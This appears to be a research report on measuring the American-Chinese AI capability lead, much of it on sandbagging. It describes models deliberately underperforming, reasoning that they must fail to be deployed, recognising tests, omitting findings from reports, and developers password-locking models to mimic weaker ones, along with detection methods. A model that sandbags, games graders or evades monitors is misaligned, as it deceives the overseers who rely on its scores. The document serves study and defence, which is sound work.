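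METR has since built harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives results that bear on whether AI can speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Because no model produced a useful design, this task cannot yet show which country's models are better at designing evaluations.

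Longer tasks are also harder to build. The forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most work that takes people more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. It suggests replacing timed human attempts with AI ratings of difficulty or with observations of real work. Many of these measures would not be in human hours, so a lead on them would have to be converted into months separately.

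### When the scale changes

Replacing tests that models have outgrown creates a new problem, because the same models get different scores on the new tests. When METR revised its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. That widened the gap between them from a factor of 16 to a factor of 59, or from four doublings to almost six. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

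Epoch AI's scores also change, because it estimates models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulty together. GPT-5.2 has 152.0 points in Epoch AI's US-China table and 153.8 in a later one, a difference equal to about a month and a half of progress at 14 points a year. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* gives Artificial Analysis scores of 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Those scores date from after the index's revision of 7 September 2026, so they aren't comparable with scores from the summer.

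Statisticians join an old scale to a new one by using tasks or models that appear on both. If a model scores 900 points on the old scale and 400 on the new one, adding 500 points to every new score converts it to the old scale. With several shared models, the analyst can average the differences. If the differences vary widely, the two tests are probably measuring different skills.

CAISI avoids a separate step by fitting old and new tests together. Its July comparison uses 15 benchmarks, nine that it now runs and six historical ones, such as MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Models tested on both kinds link the older models to the newer ones, so all 35 models have scores on one scale.

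This works only if some models score in the middle range on both tests. If two tests have 30 questions each and the new one is 1,000 points harder, a model halfway between them solves about 95 percent of the old questions and 5 percent of the new ones. Neither score measures the model's ability precisely, so a link based on this model has a standard error of about 200 points, or three and a half months of progress. If the new test is only 500 points harder, the error falls to 114 points, or two months. Testers get a better link if they introduce harder tasks gradually, before the old ones are saturated. Testing more models on both tests also helps, but only if they don't all score near the top of one test and near the bottom of the other.

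METR's link was imperfect for a more practical reason. METR kept 102 of its 170 old tasks unchanged, but it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the older ones. It joined the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new series without adjusting them. Those values may also be too high, since the values for both re-measured versions of GPT-4 fell, by 35 and 57 percent. If so, the long-run trend of one doubling every 196 days is too slow.

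Anyone who has kept the parameters of an open-weight model can test it again, but a closed model may become unavailable when the company shuts down the service. This makes the American half of the series harder to repair.

### Results that arrive late

Even a good test provides no information until somebody runs it and publishes the result. METR says one of its evaluations takes at least one to two weeks. The table compares the dates in METR's update log with the release dates in Epoch AI's table.

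| Model | Release | Added by METR | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 6 March 2025 | 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |

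For 77 days, nearly a third of an eight-month lead, METR's chart lacked the model that Epoch AI ranked highest, so anyone who relied on the chart would have underestimated the American frontier. Some models never appear, and METR warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models. Its log up to May 2026 contains no Chinese model after Kimi K2 Thinking. To test an open-weight model, METR first has to find a provider that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of the private tasks.

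Late results on Chinese models have the opposite effect. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's report is dated 8 July, but it quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the final version came out at least a month after the model. Until then, CAISI's latest figure was an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, although GLM-5.2, which was only six months behind, was already available.

American developers can shorten the delay by giving testers early access. METR (2026) had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary on launch day, 22 September. METR used five tasks chosen to show whether the model could speed up AI research, so although the result came quickly, it didn't provide a time horizon to compare with a Chinese model's.

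If testers publish American results at launch and Chinese results a month later, the latest published scores will tend to overstate the American lead. An analyst can correct for this afterwards by dating every model from its release. This doesn't work for the current month, which is usually the one officials ask about, because some of the models don't have scores yet.

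## Sandbagging: models that score below their ability on purpose

Better harnesses, larger budgets and harder tests improve a measurement only if the model is trying to score well. A model that deliberately scores below its ability is sandbagging. It may do this because of its own aims, or because its developer trained or instructed it to hide a skill, possibly on a government's orders. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) adds that careless training can also make a model score below its ability, for example when a developer tries to remove a dangerous skill but only suppresses it.

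### Why a model might hold back

A model has a motive to sandbag if a high score would stop it from getting something it wants. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, work out when this pays. Their imaginary model takes a series of tests of dangerous skills, and more dangerous answers score higher. The model is inclined to act dangerously, so its score is also its reward. If its running total reaches a threshold, the testers withdraw it and it loses everything it has gained. Otherwise they release it, and it can act without supervision for a further T′ steps. The model's best plan maximises

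expected reward during testing + P(release) × T′ × μ

where μ is the average reward of its most dangerous action.

In one simulation there were 50 tests and the threshold was 200 points. The most dangerous action earned 78.4 points on average and the safest earned 2.4. A model that always chose the dangerous action would typically cross the threshold on the third test. One that chose the safest action in every test would finish with about 120 points and, if released for 100 steps, go on to earn about 7,840. The best plan therefore relied heavily on the safest action. With a threshold of 1,000, the model could act dangerously for the first five to ten tests before switching to safer actions. It was better to switch earlier when there was more to gain after release.

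The mathematics shows that a threshold can create a motive to score low, but not that any real model has one. To act on that motive, a model would also need to recognise the test, predict what a high score would lead to, and lower its score without making the results look strange.

Small models are bad at lowering their scores convincingly. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three of them to underperform on multiple-choice questions with ten options. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini largely ignored the instruction. Meta's Llama-3-8B obeyed, but by choosing the fifth or sixth option 58 percent of the time, regardless of which answer was right. On physics questions whose right answer was the fifth option, Llama scored 33 points higher when told to underperform. Qwen could avoid right answers when the instruction was more precise. When told to pick the least likely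 option, it got 2.4 percent of the economics questions right, far below the 10 percent expected from guessing.

### The experiments of 2024

Two experiments in 2024 showed that larger models could sandbag. In the first, van der Weij and colleagues instructed models to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reports that a model given this instruction failed questions that it answered correctly under control instructions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that the model kept its general performance, so a tester who looked only at general scores would have noticed nothing wrong.

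In the second experiment, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research. They told it that developers would not deploy it if it got more than 50 percent of the answers right, but they did not tell it to fail. *Lessons from a Chimp* recounts that the model did worse than without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

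The first experiment shows that a model can follow an instruction to fail selectively, which is what a dishonest developer would need. The second comes closer to showing a model acting on its own aims, because the model worked out for itself that failing would help. But the researchers supplied both the goal and the penalty, so the result doesn't show how often a model would sandbag in an ordinary test, where nobody mentions either.

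### What testers find in current models

Current models can still sandbag on instruction, and the newest can do it on more kinds of task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice set about dangerous knowledge. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both dropped from 84.8 to 68.9 percent when OpenAI told them to underperform. On a set of 50 software engineering tasks, only Astra sandbagged when told to.

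OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that these findings rest largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The findings are therefore evidence of Astra's ability, but weak evidence of whether it would sandbag without being told to.

Audits of ordinary test runs provide evidence about what models do without such instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a check of 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities: 500 on chemical and biological weapons, 200 on cybersecurity and 150 on AI research. An automated grader flagged 18 as at least slightly suspicious. Two of these came from tasks about evading DNA order screening. In one, the model chose not to mention some limitations of its answer, and in the other it used a different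 method from the one it had described. Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging that would have changed the results.

In the other 16 flagged transcripts, Opus 5 found a way to get extra points from the grader but didn't use it because that would have been cheating. These refusals were deliberate and lowered its score, but they didn't hide any ability. They can still put the model at a disadvantage against one that cheats, unless the testers discount the cheating.

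The audit, which Anthropic describes as lightweight, relied on what the model wrote. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects to a similar check of 1,000 transcripts from that earlier model. He doubts that a model hiding its abilities would reliably say so in its visible reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview. It argues that the model may often have recognised the tests of whether it could evade monitoring, and that the testers may not have brought out its full ability. If so, the model could have sandbagged silently or underperformed by accident.

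### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes unprompted sandbagging possible. Testers usually measure it by counting how often a model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over one experimental OpenAI training run. The rates in the table come from the 2026 system cards for Astra and Opus 5.

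| Model | Tester and setting | Runs that mention a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | Apollo Research, tests of deception and sabotage | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | the same | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | the same | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | the same | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | UK AISI, tests of whether it sabotages safety research | 9.8% |

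These rates depend heavily on the test, so Opus 5's 9.8 percent doesn't mean it is less aware than Astra. UK AISI attributes the low figure mainly to new methods that make its test scenarios more realistic. When UK AISI asked Opus 5 to distinguish real deployment data from an imitation, it was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.7.

The rates are also lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found an example using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. While auditing expenses, Opus 5 noticed that it might count one receipt twice and wrote that it would note the overlap. The tool's descriptions at that moment included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the task didn't mention a grader. The final answer left out the note. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning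 Models* (2026) found that models in its tests very rarely mentioned being tested, and it also treats that rate as a minimum.

A model can recognise a test without deliberately underperforming on it. Most of the evidence that awareness changes behaviour concerns how safely models act, not how well they perform. When Anthropic suppressed internal signs of awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites similar experiments in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS, distinguishes tests of what a model would choose to do, where an aware model may act more cooperatively than it otherwise would, from tests of what it can do, where it may sandbag.

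A model that thinks it is being tested could also try harder. To find out whether awareness raises or lowers a benchmark score, testers would have to compare the same model's performance on tasks it thinks are tests and tasks it doesn't. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides part of what they would need, a method for measuring how easily models recognise a given benchmark as a test. If American models recognise the tests in a comparison more often than Chinese models do, awareness could affect the two sides differently. The table gives rates only for American models, so it cannot show whether they do.

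### Developers who hide a skill

Developers have a motive to hide a model's dangerous skill, because a high score can oblige them to add safeguards, delay a release or restrict access, and may attract regulators. They can train the model to score low, so it doesn't have to recognise tests or have goals of its own, as it would if it were sandbagging without their help.

One technique is password-locking, in which a developer trains a model to do badly unless a secret phrase appears in the prompt. Taylor and colleagues had a team of three or four people build such models from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. To qualify, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on one or more tests. The team made some of the models harder to detect by training them to copy a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. A large developer could easily fund this work,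 but keeping it secret from testers and its own staff would be harder.

The developer of a closed model could also recognise a tester's account and give it a weaker version. With an open-weight model, the tester can study or retrain the parameters. Hiding a model's ability is therefore easier for the leading American companies, which mostly keep their models closed, than for their Chinese competitors.

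The documented cases involve developers who limited a skill and disclosed it. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests about biology, and this lowered Astra's test results. Astra scored 63 percent on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, and 90 percent when OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct. The higher figure is an upper bound, since Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong if it had tried to answer them fully, but a tester who relied on the lower figure could badly underestimate the model.

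Testers can see when a model refuses a task, but they may not see other limits on its help. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion quotes the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic disclosed limits on how well the model helps people build frontier language models. Users would not see these limits, unlike Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic aimed the limits at people who break its terms of use, not at testers. But anyone who used the public version to measure skill at AI research could have recorded a low score without seeing a refusal.

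There is also evidence that developers report dangerous skills even when doing so restricts their own work. OpenAI declared that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under the company's own rules. It then had to restrict internal use and pause work that didn't meet its new safeguards. A company that routinely hid such skills would have had good reason to hide these.

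### Orders from a government

A government might want its rival to underestimate its models. A country that is behind could hope to avoid tighter export controls, and one that is ahead could hope to avoid provoking its rival into a larger effort. Either might want to hide a particular skill, such as finding flaws in the other's networks.

A government that ordered sandbagging would use the same techniques as a developer, but it would need authority over every company with a comparable model, because honest scores from any one of them would reveal the country's ability. It would also have to stop employees from talking, and it could not control an open-weight model after its release. Ordering the company not to release the model would often be simpler. An order to sandbag makes most sense when a company needs to sell a model widely but the government wants to conceal one of the model's skills.

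No such order appears to be publicly known, but this is weak reassurance because a successful one would be secret. Research on sandbagging has focused on models and developers, and little of it covers governments.

### Sandbagging in comparisons between countries

No published evidence appears to show that sandbagging has distorted a comparison between countries. CAISI, UK AISI and Epoch AI don't attribute any of the gaps they report between American and Chinese models to sandbagging. But the sandbagging audits in the system cards cover American models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its methods would catch a capable model that was trying to hide its ability.

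Published scores provide a rough check for sandbagging. If Chinese developers were hiding dangerous skills, their models should do unusually badly on hacking tests compared with harmless ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's widest gap to GPT-5.5 was on hacking challenges, but it was almost as far behind on abstract puzzles, where developers have little reason to hide skill. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, with a shorter lag in cybersecurity than overall. Ordinary differences in skill explain these results at least as well as sandbagging does.

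### The incentive to score high

Developers usually have more to gain from high scores than from low ones. Customers choose between models partly by benchmark results, investors use those results to judge whether a company is keeping up, and strong results help with recruiting. Developers get these benefits at every release, whereas high scores hurt them mostly on tests of dangerous skills.

A developer can raise its published scores without lying, by choosing favourable tests or training for popular ones. The six-month difference between V4's lag on DeepSeek's tests and its lag on CAISI's equals about 340 points, at 57 points a month. Inflation may not explain all of that difference, but it is larger than any effect sandbagging is known to have had on a published comparison.

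One company can have both incentives. It could aim for high scores in mathematics and coding to attract customers, and low scores in biology or hacking to avoid restrictions. The 2024 experiment by van der Weij and colleagues shows that a model can produce this combination of scores.

### The effect on a measured lead

The size of the distortion follows from the conversion of points into months. Let C1 be the leader's true capability and C2 the follower's, and let the frontier move r points a month. If the leader hides u1 points and the follower hides u2, the test shows C1 − u1 and C2 − u2. The measured lead in months is

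[(C1 − u1) − (C2 − u2)] / r = (C1 − C2)/r − (u1 − u2)/r

The first term on the right is the true lead, so the measurement understates the true lead by (u1 − u2)/r months. If the follower hides more than the leader, that figure is negative and the measured lead is too long. If both hide the same amount, the errors cancel.

The table applies the formula to CAISI's 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 57 points a month. The hidden amounts are hypothetical.

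| Hidden by GPT-5.5 | Hidden by V4 | True gap in points | True lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 460 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 560 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 460 | 8.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 360 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 460 | 0 | 0 |

If one side's model scored 100 points below its ability, the lead would change by less than two months. V4 would have to be scoring below its ability by the full 460-point gap to equal GPT-5.5. Sandbagging on that scale across nine tests is hard to believe without other evidence.

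Models can easily sandbag by smaller amounts. Astra and Sol's drop from 84.8 to 68.9 percent on WMDP cut their odds of a correct answer by a factor of 2.5. If the questions were equally hard, that would be 160 points on a scale like CAISI's, or almost three months. By the same calculation, Astra's refusals on the laboratory questions could lower its score by up to about 290 points, or five months. If testers failed to correct for it, an openly announced safeguard could therefore distort a comparison more than the covert sandbagging that OpenAI tested.

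The same formula covers score inflation, which counts as a negative amount of hiding. If the leader hides 100 points and the follower inflates its score by 100, the measured lead is 200/57 = 3.5 months too short.

### Where the formula fails

The formula depends on the true value of r, which sandbagging can also distort. Suppose that GPT-5.5 had sandbagged by 100 points and scored 1160, while V4 and GPT-5 had scored at their full ability. The gap to V4 would shrink from 460 points to 360. But the American frontier's apparent gain in the eight months since GPT-5 would also fall to 360 points, or 45 a month, so the estimated lag would still be 360/45, or eight months. CAISI's matching method would also be unaffected, because it doesn't use GPT-5.5's score. Sandbagging by the newest American models therefore has little effect on a backward lag, but sandbagging by the follower or by the older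 model it matches does affect it.

Using a single u for each model also assumes that the model hides the same amount of ability in every skill. Suppose the leader hides 300 points, but only in cybersecurity, which makes up a fifth of the overall score. The overall score falls by roughly 60 points, and the lead looks about a month too short. If cybersecurity advances at the same speed as the overall score, the lead in cybersecurity looks more than five months too short. The estimate that matters most to a defence ministry can therefore be badly wrong even when the overall estimate is nearly right.

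More capable models may also hide more of their ability, as Astra's advantage over Sol at sandbagging suggests. In the model by Dyer and colleagues, only an agent able to cross the threshold has anything to hide. Suppose the leader's true level in a dangerous skill is 1260 points, the follower's is 800, and any model that scores above 900 faces restrictions. The leader hides 360 points to stay at 900 and the follower hides none, so the measured lead falls from eight months to less than two. Once the follower's true level also passes 900, both models score 900 and the measured lead is zero, however far apart they really are. The threshold then caps scores as a saturated benchmark does, but harder questions would not raise the cap.

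## Detecting and reversing sandbagging

Harder questions do not expose a model that fails on purpose, so testers need other ways to find out what it can do. Sandbagging is hard to detect because it is a shortfall from an ability that nobody has measured. *Propensities Please* (2026) avoids this problem in the laboratory by testing a model with and without a warning that the question belongs to a test of dangerous capabilities and that a high score will lead to the removal of some abilities. The difference between the two scores shows how much the model holds back. A tester with a finished model can't rely on this comparison, because the model may take any hard question for a test and hold back even without the warning.

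Researchers have worked on both detection and recovery. Detection means establishing that a model is hiding something. Recovery means bringing out the hidden ability, whether or not anyone has shown that the model was hiding it. Correcting an estimate of a country's lead requires a new score, which only recovery produces.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues tried many of the methods in December 2025, in a joint study by UK AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They set up a game between two teams. The builders prepared five models, two that underperformed under certain conditions and three that did not. The auditors received the models and their scores on up to five tests, and had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

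Of the two sandbagging models, Cedar underperformed on most of the tests and Oak only on hacking challenges. The builders also included three honest models meant to provoke false alarms. Baobab and Maple had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages in the middle of an argument. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that only made it look bigger.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

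| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbags on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. The probabilities of sandbagging they reported probably exaggerate how sure they were, because the rules required at least 90 percent for a sandbagging model and at most 50 percent for an honest one. The auditors ran out of time before they could train Yew at all or train Oak on hacking tasks. Later analysis suggests that with that training they would have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew.

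### Reading answers and changing prompts

The least demanding approach uses only what a model writes. The auditors read transcripts and had AI agents compare them with transcripts from a small model they knew to be honest. In a practice game with simpler models, this raised no false alarms and exposed one of the two sandbagging models, because its mistakes were obviously deliberate. It failed against Cedar, which the builders had trained to make the same kinds of mistake as a weaker model. After the first phase, the auditors were confident that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

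Meanwhile, the honest models came under suspicion. One AI agent noticed that Baobab had scored 49.9 percent on the GPQA science questions, and suggested that it was aiming for an inconspicuous result. The auditors expected Yew to do better than the small honest model and grew suspicious when it didn't, although the two were the same model. A tester who overestimates a Chinese model could likewise mistake its real limits for sandbagging.

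The auditors also tried at least 16 prompts, reasoning that if one happened to stop a model from sandbagging, that model would improve more than an honest one. Cedar improved less than some honest models. Honest models also responded to apparently irrelevant prompts, and each responded to different ones, so the auditors had no standard for judging whether a gain was suspicious.

When a model reasons in writing, testers can read its reasoning as well as its answers, but the reasoning can be false. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* cites an experiment in which monitors reading models' reasoning missed covert sandbagging 16 to 36 percent of the time.

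### Training on one correct answer

Training worked far better. For each test, the auditors picked a question the model had done poorly on, took a correct solution from a stronger model, trained the suspected model repeatedly on that one solution, and reran the test. One example is too little to teach a model chemistry, but it can change whether the model uses the chemistry it has already learned.

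This removed the sandbagging in every case, counting the experiments on Oak after the game. But it also raised the scores of some honest models. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on GPQA, so the auditors still believed it was sandbagging there. The small honest model gained 10 points on a reasoning test.

The size of a gain also doesn't reliably show how much ability a model was hiding. Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose about 35 points after training, but only 13 when the builders unlocked it, so an auditor who treated the whole training gain as hidden ability would have overestimated the sandbagging almost threefold. The gains on the tic-tac-toe test were the least meaningful. Most models rose to nearly 100 percent because the opponent always replied in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves from its one example.

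Whether a training example reverses sandbagging depends on which test it comes from. Training Cedar on a GPQA question raised its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged broadly. Training Oak on other tests did not raise its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not recover any hidden ability either, although earlier studies had reported some success with this method.

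For open-ended work such as research, testers may have no correct answers to train the model on. They could instead use reinforcement learning, having the model make many attempts and rewarding the good ones. But if every attempt failed, they would have nothing to reward.

### Scores below chance

On a multiple-choice test, a model that avoids the right answers can give itself away by doing worse than a model that knows nothing. Psychologists use the same idea to identify patients who fake memory loss. Suppose a test has n questions with four options each. The probability that a pure guesser gets k or fewer right is

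P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) × (1/4)^i × (3/4)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to i = k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. For 100 questions, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Right answers out of 100 | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 15% |
| 15 or fewer | 1.1% |
| 10 or fewer | 0.014% |

A model that gets only ten answers right almost certainly knows the answers to many of the other questions. The test needs many questions, because a model guessing on a 20-question test gets one or none right 2.4 percent of the time. Testers also have to exclude questions to which the model gave no valid answer, since these lower the score without showing that the model avoided right answers.

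Cacioli looked for this pattern in three small models that he had told to underperform, using 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 scores was below the 10 percent expected from guessing, and the lowest was 15.6 percent. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction, and the third, Llama-3-8B, favoured certain answer positions.

His follow-up study rotated the options, moving every answer to a new position, to check whether Llama was responding to the positions or to what the options said. Llama chose the fifth option 51 percent of the time before the rotation and 50 percent after it. It scored 72 percent when the right answer was in fifth place and 4 percent when it was in first. The evidence was weaker on individual questions, where Llama repeated the same letter only 37 percent of the time, short of the 50 percent threshold set in advance for confirmation.

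A tester can measure this habit with the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 10

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in position i. H is 1 if the model uses all ten positions equally and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.97 to 0.68 when it sandbagged. The measure is very easy to compute, but it has worked on only one model, and nobody knows how often an unusual prompt would trigger it in a model that isn't sandbagging. A more capable model could pick wrong answers by their content, without lowering its entropy.

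Larger models can score below chance. When Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to underperform, it got only 6.5 percent of a set of school science questions right (*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, 2026). Most questions in that set have four options, so guessing would give about 25 percent. But a model can sandbag without scoring that low. In the same study, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, when told to underperform, still got about 49 percent of questions about dangerous knowledge right, so a check for below-chance scores would not flag it.

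### Adding noise to the parameters

A tester with access to a model's parameters can check for sandbagging by disturbing them and seeing whether the model's score improves. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) introduced this method. The tester adds a small random number to each parameter, runs the test, and repeats with larger random numbers. The score falls steadily for a model that isn't sandbagging but can rise for one that is, probably because the noise disrupts the behaviour that lowers the score before it destroys the underlying skill.

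The effect is clearest in models that have simply been told to sandbag, but even there it depends on chance. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a student project that repeated the experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, found the improvement only with some sets of random numbers.

Noise raises scores much less in models trained to sandbag than in models only told to. Taylor and colleagues divided each model's best score with noise by its score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where a trained model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't, compared with about 2 for models only told to sandbag. A trained model that scores 50 percent without noise would rise to about 55 percent if it was sandbagging and 52 percent if it wasn't. Some of the gain when a model isn't sandbagging may be chance, because the tester keeps the best of several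 noisy runs.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found noise even less effective in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. In 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, noise recovered at most 3 percent of the difference between the locked and unlocked scores.

### Reading and editing activations

An activation probe is a small formula that scores a model's internal state. In the auditing game, the auditors told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and recorded its activations as it processed true and false statements. They then looked for the weighted sum of activations that best separated honesty from dishonesty, and calculated the same sum while the model took a test.

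The probes correctly flagged Cedar. Its dishonesty scores were high on many tests, and analysis after the game showed that they fell when the builders unlocked it. The auditors saw the high scores but didn't trust them enough to change their verdict. They had good reasons for doubt, since a harmless verbal habit was setting off the probes on Baobab. The probes didn't detect sandbagging in Oak at all.

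A probe may also detect only one kind of sandbagging. Le and colleagues built probes using school science questions, and these almost perfectly identified sandbagging on questions about dangerous knowledge. But the probes did no better than guessing when the sandbagging had a different cause, such as an instruction instead of training. Testers therefore need to know why a model might be sandbagging before they can tell which probe to build.

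Le and colleagues also used activations to recover the hidden ability. They compared a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged, and found the direction v in which the two differed most on average. Then they replaced the activations h at a few layers with

h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv

The term h·v measures how far the activations lie along that direction, and t is its value when the model is honest. The edit therefore changes only the part of the model's state that distinguishes honesty from sandbagging. The model's accuracy hardly changes until the edit has covered about 60 percent of the distance to the honest value, and then it jumps.

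On the 11 locked models, this method recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden performance, about the same as retraining. A figure above 100 means the model did slightly better than when unlocked. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging answers were enough to find the direction, and the pairs could come from harmless questions.

The method's weakness is that it relies on honest answers, which the researchers could produce because they had the password. Without it, they recovered only about 28 percent. Both the method and retraining also failed on a harder kind of model, which scrambles its own activations whenever the password is missing.

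### Switching off attention heads

Language models contain hundreds or thousands of attention heads, units that each pull in information from earlier parts of the text. Niyigaba and colleagues asked whether these heads interact differently when a model sandbags. They gave four models the same 400 questions twice, once telling them to answer correctly and once telling them to underperform, and measured how strongly the outputs of each pair of heads varied together. They then linked the quarter of pairs that varied together most strongly and sorted the heads into groups with many links within each group.

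When the models sandbagged, heads had fewer links within their own groups. This held for all four models and all four ways of forming the groups. The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered some of the models' hidden performance, more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did. The models' honest scores fell by at most 1.25 points.

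Switching off attention heads helped most when combined with other methods. Llama-3.3-70B answered 16.5 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly when told to underperform. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised this to 20 percent, and also switching off the heads raised it to 47 percent. When the researchers retrained the selected heads instead, accuracy reached 77 percent, slightly above the 74 percent from a common retraining method.

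They also tried the methods on two Mistral models that other researchers had locked with a password. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Locked base model | Locked instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 16 | 16 |
| Retraining the whole model | 28 | 18 |
| Retraining a small add-on | 39 | 21 |
| Retraining selected heads | 52 | 52 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 |

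Ordinary retraining did badly here, although it recovered everything in the auditing game. The difference may be due to the training examples, since Niyigaba and colleagues used general-knowledge questions and these Mistral models hide answers about dangerous topics. Training Oak on the wrong test had failed in the same way. In the table, putting five solved examples in the prompt did about as well as the new method, and it requires no access to the parameters. Changing the prompt had mostly misled the auditors in the auditing game, so the same method can succeed on one locked model and fail on another.

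### From recovery to a corrected lead

Suppose a tester detects that DeepSeek V4 Pro is sandbagging on CAISI's tests but can't recover the hidden ability. The American lead is then shorter than the measured 8.1 months, but the tester doesn't know by how much. If retraining recovers the ability, the tester can subtract the recovered points from the gap and convert the remaining gap into months.

False alarms matter less when recovering hidden ability than when detecting sandbagging. Baobab wasn't sandbagging, but if its 10-point gain on GPQA holds up on fresh questions, the original test still underestimated its ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the test tasks before measuring dangerous capabilities, without first trying to prove that a model is sandbagging.

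To compare countries, testers would have to retrain both sides' models. If retraining adds 100 points to any model, whether or not it was sandbagging, a tester who retrains only V4 will report a lead of 6.3 months when the correct figure is still 8.1. CAISI's method matches V4 with GPT-5, so a tester who retrains V4 also has to retrain GPT-5, with OpenAI's help.

The training questions must also differ from the scoring questions, or a model may memorise the answers, as happened with tic-tac-toe.

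### Trained sandbagging and natural sandbagging

Nearly all of these results come from models that researchers instructed or trained to fail. Such models are a good stand-in for those of a dishonest developer, who would use similar techniques. Cedar shows that a small team can build a model that careful auditors trust more than they trust honest models.

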